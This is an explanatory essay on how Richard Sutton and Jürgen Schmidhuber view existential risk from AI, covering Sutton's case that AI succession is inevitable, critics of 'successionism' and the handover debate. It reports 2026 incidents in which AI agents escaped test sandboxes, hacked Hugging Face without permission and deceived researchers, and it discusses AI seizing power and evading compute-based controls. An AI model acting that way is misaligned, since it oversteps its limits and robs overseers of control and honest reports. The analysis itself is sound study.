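# Where Sutton, Schmidhuber, Russell and Mitchell Stand on Existential Risk from AI

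## The question, the people and the evidence

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Philosophers and computer scientists discussed it long before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The argument then moved into newspapers and parliaments, where people usually sort AI researchers into the alarmed and the dismissive. Those two labels leave out much of what four senior researchers think. Richard Sutton accepts that AI will succeed humanity. Jürgen Schmidhuber expects advanced AI to lose interest in humans. Stuart Russell was worried years before ChatGPT, and Melanie Mitchell doubts the assumptions about intelligence behind the worry.

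### Four claims inside one phrase

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term its usual definition, a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This wording refers to intelligent life rather than people. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, stated explicitly that "humanity" here does not mean the biological species, in a passage reproduced in the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*. So a future in which machines replaced people and flourished might not count as an existential catastrophe for Bostrom, even though humans would have permanently lost control of it. The choice of definition therefore matters a lot when describing the position of a researcher like Sutton.

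Someone who calls AI an existential risk usually means four things at once:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, will come.
2. It will escape human control.
3. That would be a catastrophe.
4. People should do something about it now.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the next. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cut the first three more finely, into six premises about the world by 2070:

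- People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for those plans.
- They have strong incentives to build it.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
- Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage.
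- The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
- This is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the overall probability is the product of six numbers. Carlsmith arrived at about 5% in April 2021 and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. Two researchers can differ by a factor of ten on the total while differing much less on each premise. Someone who gives every premise 60% gets just under 5%, and someone who gives every premise 90% gets 53%.

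In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) set out an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify "survival stories", ways humanity could survive into the far future because one of the premises is false. This is a useful test of a sceptic's position, because believing that AI will never become that powerful is a very different reason for calm from believing that it will but will leave us alone.

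The first claim may not be necessary. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" path, an open takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller harms from AI weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. A researcher who thinks superintelligence will never exist could still worry about the accumulative path.

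Most writers take the third claim for granted. Carlsmith is more careful and does not assume that humans should always keep power. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems *impose* on people who have lost control of them, and he leaves open how to judge a handover that people choose.

The fourth claim is about priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one argument against it. According to this argument, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, and society has good reasons to reduce human frailty anyway, so there is little need to spend significant resources on AI takeover scenarios. The paper describes the final step as open to debate. That step looks like the weak one, because general efforts against human failings may come too late or miss the specific problem. But someone who accepts the argument can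 agree that the risk is real and still decline to fund work on it.

### The four researchers and the familiar picture

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding and penalizing its actions rather than giving it examples to copy. He and Andrew Barto wrote the standard textbook on the subject and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta in Canada.

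Jürgen Schmidhuber works on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a network design that can retain information over long sequences and was later widely used in speech recognition and machine translation. He is a professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia.

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that generations of AI students have used. In 2016 Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to.

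Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico. She studies analogy and abstraction in people and machines. This work began with Copycat, a program she developed with Douglas Hofstadter that solves letter puzzles by analogy. She also wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) for general readers.

Most people associate this dispute with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun rather than with any of these four. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Bengio became alarmed the same year and has since founded LawZero,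 a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called for treaties like those on nuclear weapons. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

### The same exposure to language models

All seven have watched the arrival of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT introduced the public to one in late 2022, and many experts revised their expectations. Hinton, who had thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was decades away, shortened his estimate.

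By 2026 the same kind of model also runs agents, programs that take actions on their own. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from test environments and entered real computer systems without permission (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

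The Hugging Face attack did not bring people closer together. LeCun told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test agents. He therefore considers the problem one of engineering and oversight, and "totally preventable". In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton makes nearly the same observation, that the main concern of present systems "is to achieve whatever goal you give them". But he sees this as the problem itself, because a system bent on a goal may derive subgoals of its own, such as keeping itself running or taking control away from people who are in the way. He also stressed that the agents had worked together and deceived the researchers about what they did.

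LeCun doesn't think today's agents are harmless either. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their own actions and that this "might be dangerous". This fear of incompetent machines differs from Hinton's fear of competent ones.

Staff at the leading AI companies see unreleased models and internal test results, while Sutton, Schmidhuber, Russell and Mitchell are academics who judge those companies from outside. All four already had decades of theoretical work behind them when ChatGPT appeared.

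### The alarm of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

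The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Christiano was making only the second claim, conditional on the first. Hubinger's estimate combines three of the four claims.

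The estimate was personal, not a company forecast, and, as The Next Web pointed out, nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that "doom" covers several different paths, from terrorists with AI-designed biological weapons to systems that resist shutdown, and that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Two people who both say 10% may therefore mean quite different things.

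Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with two earlier warnings from departing staff. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The argument had hardly changed by the time Coxon posted, but the public had turned against data centres and electricity bills. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. Cascades spread true warnings as readily as false ones, so the view count is not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

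In Washington, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and President Trump spoke of hoaxes.

Much of the press commentary was hostile to the warning, for largely unrelated reasons. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This is an objection to the fourth claim, and it could be right even if the other three are true. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. This is a weak charge against Coxon personally, since he says he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested.

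Unlike those who doubt the technology, Franzen (2026) finds reassurance in how intelligent AI could become. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, he writes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence, and that the greater danger is people using AI against one another. He offers this as a belief and gives little evidence that intelligence brings such values.

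The most useful reply came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the prospect of extinction by 2030 but defended Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. That distinction seems right, because the resignation and Hubinger's reply are strong evidence that people inside the companies hold these beliefs but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are correct.

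### What talks, debates and surveys can show

The evidence about what senior researchers think comes in several kinds, and each has its own blind spot.

Talks, essays and interviews are the best source for people's reasons, but speakers choose which reasons to give and leave a good deal out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of LLMs to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many AI researchers, into conclusions and the premises behind them. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left value judgments unstated more often than any other kind of premise, in 42.5% of cases. So a listener may learn in detail why someone expects humans to lose control but hear almost nothing about why that would be bad. Koçak and her colleagues also caution that the reasons people express may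 differ from their private ones.

Their method does help locate a disagreement. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Other pairs may not have this much in common, especially if one member is comfortable with succession, the passing of power over the future from present-day humans to AI or to AI-augmented humans.

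In a debate or an open letter, a researcher has to take a side. At the 2023 Munk Debate, for example, Mitchell argued alongside LeCun and against Bengio, whatever the differences between their reasons. Open letters leave out even more detail. The best-known one, from May 2023, is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Signing it commits a researcher to the fourth claim but reveals very little about how likely they think the other three are.

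Surveys can show how common a view is, and they reach people who never give talks or sign letters, but they only record answers to the questions asked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts to rate nine statements. None of the statements was about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity, so experts who look forward to that and experts who dread it could have given the same answers.

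## Sutton's talks and interviews on succession by AI

Sutton expects AI to become more intelligent than people and to take power from them, which is most of what alarmed researchers expect too. He is unusual in that he doesn't think this has to be bad, a view Field's nine statements could not have revealed.

### Statements from 2015 to 2026

Sutton's view predates ChatGPT. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Garrison Lovely describes a 2015 talk in which Sutton asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. Sutton then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe".

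In a 2022 keynote for the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), Sutton urged the province to aim at understanding intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence. He compared that achievement to "the rise of human life on Earth". The idea of becoming such beings returns in his later argument, where people who augment themselves count among the successors.

In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Mohammad Rifat describes a 2023 session in Toronto at which Sutton asked whether AI must always be a tool or servant. Sutton suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens, but not others, such as self-driving cars. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so people and AI systems with different goals might do the same. He also thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves.

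In a July 2023 talk, Sutton said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Critics still quote both lines. He told Lovely that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans", as Jacobin quotes him.

In 2025, soon after winning the Turing Award, Sutton called AI doomers "out of line" and their concerns overblown. His closing keynote at Amii's Upper Bound conference that year, covered in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, was mostly about politics. He told the audience to meet intelligent machines with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He used the same phrase in his abstract for *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026 at IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA. He told the Upper Bound audience that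 philosophy is only a hobby for him and that he spends his days programming algorithms, but he has had the hobby for more than ten years, and his main idea has hardly changed in that time.

### The argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton gave the reasoning behind all this in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world.
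2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel, the podcast host who interviewed him, said he agreed with all four steps of Sutton's argument, so he didn't challenge them.

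Step one describes the world correctly, but the argument needs a stronger claim. Slowing or stopping AI would require the countries and companies that can build the most capable systems to agree on that one subject, not on how to run the world. Governments that agree on little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That case was much easier, since substitutes were available and there was little to gain from cheating, so it is only weak evidence about AI. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues more generally against the belief that technology follows a fixed course. He concedes that humanity coordinates badly at present, but says its ability to coordinate could improve. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that disempowers humans.

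Sutton also actively opposes the coordination that would make step one false. In the Upper Bound keynote, he listed letters calling for a pause, attempts to align AI with people's goals, and limits on computing power as examples of "centralized control". If governments take his advice, step one will stay true, but succession will then be partly the result of a choice.

Step two, that people will "figure out how intelligence works", is hard to doubt in the long run, and Sutton's argument doesn't depend on a date. According to BetaKit, he had earlier put the chance of something like AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. But the quoted phrase could mean understanding intelligence or merely building it. Sutton complained to Patel that large language models are so complex that nobody knows what information went into them, and companies have built very capable systems without the understanding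 he has in mind. This ambiguity doesn't weaken the prediction, because a machine can become powerful whether or not anyone understands it.

The best technical support for step three is that software is easy to copy. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital mind could learn something once and pass it to all its copies. He also pointed to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed its champion predecessor, AlphaGo, by learning only from its own games. Neither fact shows that researchers "won't stop", which is a claim about people and again depends on step one.

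Step four of Sutton's argument, which links intelligence to power, has the least support. Among people, the two go together only loosely. Sutton remarked in the same interview that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs. Greater intelligence is not a plausible explanation for why some people have that control. The comparison between species supports him better. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees because humans are much more intelligent, and superintelligence might exceed human intelligence by as much.

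At the Toronto session, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected that the historical record has "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This seems too strong, since humans have wiped out many species, often by taking their habitat without meaning to exterminate them. The objection also doesn't address step four, which is a prediction about a shift of power, not about killing. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance. The panel also agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that culture and individual decisions can matter. These points are hard to reconcile with a strict belief in inevitability.

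The plausibility of step four depends largely on what "intelligent" means. Sutton uses a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". On that definition, anything intelligent has goals, and resources help with nearly any goal. This makes the step quite plausible for the kind of AI Sutton wants to build, but much less plausible for a system that answers questions and has no goals.

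"Inevitable" is too strong a word even if each of the four steps is likely. As with Carlsmith's premises, the probabilities multiply, so four steps at 90% each give only about 66%. The four steps also don't imply extinction, and the conclusion is broader than the headlines about it suggest. Succession would include a world run by people with AI-enhanced brains, or one in which machines hold most of the power and ordinary humans live well.

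### From inevitable to welcome

Even if succession is inevitable, Sutton needs further reasons to welcome it, since ageing is also inevitable so far and few people celebrate it. He doesn't always separate the question of whether succession is inevitable from the question of whether it is good. In the abstract for the UCLA talk, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it. He was more careful with Patel, saying that succession could have good or bad outcomes and that he was asking how we should feel about it. But if some outcomes are much worse than others, the inevitability of succession is a reason to work hard for a good one.

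Sutton's broadest argument for succession is based on the history of the universe, an outlook he shares to some extent with Schmidhuber. He asks people to set aside their human point of view and take that of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children but don't know how to design one. Sutton thinks we are now entering an age of design, in which people build minds they understand and those minds design others. Because the designers understand what they build, they can change it in ways and at speeds that replication does not allow. He counts this as one of "the four great stages of the universe" and thinks humans should be proud of starting it.

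Even if this history is right, it doesn't show that the later stages are better. Sigal Samuel puts this objection well in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), where she writes that value does not come from "some cosmic vantage point", because a thing always has value to someone. Sutton also draws too sharp a contrast between replication and design. Today's companies don't really understand the models they train, rather as parents don't really understand the children they produce. The learning machines he prefers would pick up most of what they know from experience that no designer planned.

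Another of his reasons, he told Patel, is that it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as part of humanity. He said we could call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide they are not us and be horrified. Sutton admitted that this puzzled him, because people hold their view so strongly that it hardly seems like a choice.

He took the comparison further with the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing (reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). When the reporter asked if he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he said he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The reporter had previously divided AI researchers into optimists who think alignment is no problem and doomers who want a time-out. Sutton struck him as a "third type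 of person, asking, what's the big deal, anyway?" (quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*).

The family comparison is weaker than it sounds. Parents do not want an off button for their children, partly because a child is a person with feelings and partly because one badly behaved child cannot threaten everybody else. Sutton would have to show that both reasons apply to superintelligence. In his remark to Lovely, he assumes that consciousness would continue in the machines, but he defines intelligence only in terms of goals and computation. If AI systems pursued goals without experiencing anything, the "light of humanity" that he wants to preserve would be lost.

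He also told Patel that humanity may be the best thing there has been, but that its track record is not "super good" and the present situation is "pretty bad". He thinks people's feelings about succession depend a lot on how content they are with the world as it is.

Sutton's most forceful public argument against controlling AI is political. At Upper Bound he compared calls to control AI with calls to control people through speech restrictions, tariffs and economic sanctions, and said the arguments were "eerily similar" because fear drives both. He prefers decentralized cooperation, in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admitted that humans often "suck" at it.

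Cooperation of this kind has worked well between parties who need each other or can defend themselves. If the most intelligent things accumulate power, as in step four, it is doubtful that humans would stay in that position. A decentralized world might end up with many AI systems keeping one another in check and humans with little to bargain with, which puts Sutton's forecast in tension with his support for decentralization.

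### Patel's objections and Sutton's replies

Patel accepted the forecast but did not agree that it was cause for celebration. He said that calling AI systems part of humanity gives little reassurance, because the Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over what happens anyway. That is true, but it doesn't answer Patel, because people with no say over who governs them still have a lot at stake in whether the government is murderous.

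Patel then turned to Sutton's openness to change. He noted that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have been wise to ask what was coming next. Sutton partly agreed, saying of the future, "We should try to make it good." But he warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always have things their way because they were here first. He would rather people worked on their own goals and families, which they can control much better than the universe. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way, since people who want different futures will end up in conflict.

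Patel's last objection used Sutton's own comparison with children. He argued that good parents don't plan a child's career but do try to pass on sound values, and that people could do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm without waiting for philosophers to agree. This seems to be the strongest point in the exchange, and Sutton did not really contest it. He added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this very important.

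Consent is also the principle that fits worst with the rest of Sutton's position. In the four-step argument, succession happens because nobody is in charge, so nobody can ask for consent or accept a refusal. A person who declines to be augmented will still live in a world run by augmented people or machines. Making the change voluntary would require some way to stop it when people refuse, which is close to the human control that Russell argues for and Sutton distrusts. If Sutton means what he says about consent, he should share at least some of Carlsmith's worry about AI systems disempowering people without their consent.

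### Why he thinks language models are the wrong start

Sutton does not expect today's chatbots to be the successors. He complained that language models start "in the wrong place", and Patel described his view of them with the phrase "dead end".

Sutton argues that language models learn to mimic people. People have a model of the world, but a system that copies what they say can predict only what a person would say, not what will happen. He also says such a system has no goal. When Patel suggested that predicting the next piece of text is a goal, Sutton answered that it doesn't count because the prediction changes nothing in the outside world. Without a goal, he argues, the system has no standard for telling a good action from a bad one, so it cannot learn from how things turn out.

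Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and suggested that they must have had the goal of solving the problem. Sutton granted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case. Its rules are known in advance, so a machine can plan with them, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting.

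The part about goals is much less convincing now. Companies use reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, to train language models on long tasks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 kept pursuing an objective through many steps. His point about learning has held up better. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after its release. There are exceptions, such as the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model with data from its users, as Sutton's former student Khurram Javed mentions in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But Cursor does this in large batches, and no single user can teach the model something for their own purposes.

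Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argued that general methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people read it as a case for ever larger language models. Sutton told Sequoia that these models are both a positive and a negative example, because they use enormous computing power but learn from human writing, which will run out. He now puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is more generous than "dead end" suggests.

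Sutton told Patel that the success of neural networks with language had surprised him, but it did not change his mind about succession, which he had been defending since at least 2015. His forecast never depended on language models, so their limits, which reassure some people, do not weaken it. If he is right about those limits, the successors will be another kind of machine, one that has its own goals and keeps learning after its makers release it.

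### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab with Javed to build such a machine. He said current deep-learning methods were "weak and inefficient" and needed a thorough reworking, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

The founders start from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so every agent must rely on rough approximations and keep correcting them for the part of the world it encounters. For this reason Sutton calls synthetic data, the artificial examples companies generate to train their models, "a big mistake". A program that generates examples describes a much smaller world than the real one, and human experts still have to decide which examples are good.

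The agent that Sutton described to Patel has four parts:

- A policy chooses what to do in each situation.
- A value function estimates how well things are going in the long run.
- A perception component works out what situation the agent is in.
- A transition model predicts what each action will lead to.

The value function lets the agent learn before it knows the final result. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. Sutton helped invent this method, temporal-difference learning. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, of which reward is only a small part.

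The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites what a network knew before. Sutton told Sequoia that this is "totally curable" and gave two ingredients of a cure. The first is to give every weight its own learning speed, which the system also learns. Most weights would then barely change in response to a new example, which protects old knowledge. The second is continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. In ordinary training, the weights start out random and gradually lose their variety. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with random weights, and training then determines which are useful.

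Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible now, because just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton argues that if computing doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need only 20. In five years, the same rate gives only a tenfold improvement, so the system would have to run on 200 watts today.

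Success would also make AI harder to control. Limits on computing power are a plausible policy because the most capable systems need huge data centres, which governments can find. Governments could not easily find a superintelligence that uses as much electricity as a light bulb. A system that never stops learning may also behave differently a month after it passes its safety tests. Sutton described to Patel a related danger to the AI itself, which could take in viruses or "hidden goals" that warp its mind when it absorbs knowledge from its copies.

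### The critics of successionism

By 2026 critics were calling people who welcome replacement by AI "AI successionists". In a Vox article that May, Samuel defined them as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong to suppress AI or align it with human values, and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. She had attended a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", where she met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One researcher from a major AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in it.

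Samuel agrees with the successionists that humans have always changed themselves and will not look the same in a million years, so defending the species as it is now is not enough. She wants a new humanism that can say which changes to accept. Her definition of a successionist only partly fits Sutton. He rejects strict alignment and has spoken calmly about extinction, but he argues more from the inevitability of succession than from the machines' moral superiority, and he wants the change to be voluntary.

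The philosopher Émile Torres criticized Sutton in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Torres (2026) later argued in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term "AI successionism" hides a larger group in Silicon Valley. People in this group reject replacement by wholly new machines but want transformed humans, such as uploaded minds, to take over from our species. Torres thinks this would also end in extinction, because the new beings would have no reason to keep ordinary humans who use up resources.

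The distinction is useful because Sutton's phrase "AI or augmented humans" covers both groups. The prediction of extinction is more doubtful. People keep many animals alive that are of no use to them, and posthumans who had once been human might do the same for their human relatives. Torres also counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the "pro-extinctionists", while conceding that he would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Believing that a plan would lead to extinction doesn't show that its supporters want extinction.

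Torres's essay was partly a response to Samuel and to the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who had also written about successionism. Häggström's position is nearly the opposite of Sutton's. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) calls for people to "pull the emergency brakes" on AI almost immediately.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, argues that the idea spreads because people who build a dangerous technology feel a tension between their work and its risks, and can relieve it by deciding that replacement would be good or that humanity is not worth much. This may well describe some people at AI companies, but it can't show that they are wrong, since a comforting belief may still be true.

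### Handing over decisions by choice

In November 2026 the argument shifted to a different proposal, called "handover", that people should deliberately let AI make the big decisions. Its supporters generally want humanity to survive. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog had argued for it in June in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). The blogger wants people to pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and revise their values, but only once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested.

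Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) brought the idea to a wider audience by attacking it. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

Later that month Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that such support was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover. Teslo had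 moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published, so her figure is best treated as an impression.

Handover and Sutton's succession could both leave AI in charge, but they rely on nearly opposite assumptions. Handover requires people to solve alignment, check that they have succeeded and then make a decision together. Sutton thinks people cannot agree on what values to give AI, and his four-step argument does not depend on anyone deciding anything. Alexander's single godlike AI would also be the most centralized form of control imaginable, and Sutton has argued against centralized control for years.

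## Schmidhuber's interviews on why AI will lose interest in humans

Like Sutton, Schmidhuber expects AI to overtake people and regards this as a stage in the history of the universe. Unlike Sutton in his four-step argument, he also gives reasons to think that people will be fine afterwards. His best-known reason is that advanced AI will have little interest in humans.

### The forecast and his own calm

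In his interviews, Schmidhuber predicts that superintelligent AI will pay little attention to people, and he is not bothered by the prospect of it overtaking them. Many alarmed researchers also expect an AI with no feelings about humans, but that indifference is what frightens them.

Schmidhuber's own calm is clearest in Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. Asked what he would say to people who worry that robots will be better than them, he said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him, and that he considered this "the natural next step for mankind". He said AI would help the universe become more complex and eventually colonize the Milky Way, which humans never could. He doubted that it was desirable for people to remain at the summit of creation.

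This doesn't mean that people will be safe, since AI could colonize the galaxy and leave nobody alive on Earth. Schmidhuber is calm both because he believes AI will leave people alone and because he thinks the next stage of the universe's progress is wonderful in itself. Only the first reason can reassure someone who doesn't share his enthusiasm for that progress. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he said that humans will not stay "the crown of creation", but that they can find beauty in being part of the process.

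### His statements from 2011 to 2026

In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, emailed Schmidhuber some questions and published his answers as *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He put the probability that badly made AI would wipe people out at "Low for the next few months". He thought it quite likely that within a few decades an AI at or below human level would improve itself to far beyond that level in hours or days, mostly because some of his own work seemed "almost there". One example was his Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will serve its goal. He also said that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed".

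He sounded more reassuring in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), where he said he would be very surprised if there were no AIs smarter than people within a few decades, but that such AIs would move away into space and have very little to do with humans.

After ChatGPT's release, interviewers asked Schmidhuber more about extinction. In May 2023 he told the Guardian that nobody could stop AI development, because countries have different goals and would not all join a moratorium. The same month, he told Forbes that an AI arms race was not remotely as great an existential threat as nuclear warheads. In June, on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, he called the open letters about AI's dangers "weird" and said he suspected that some of the people who wrote them wanted attention.

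Language models do not seem to have changed his forecast. In 2014, years before ChatGPT, he noticed that major events in history seemed to follow one another ever faster, and extrapolated this pattern to a turning point in about 2040, as he explains in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture*. ChatGPT didn't surprise him much. In a talk for the Spanish bank BBVA, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he traced the G, P and T in its name to his own group's work around 1990, a claim to credit that other researchers dispute. He also said that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, and so a million times cheaper in thirty, and that people would then smile at how impressed everyone had been by language models.

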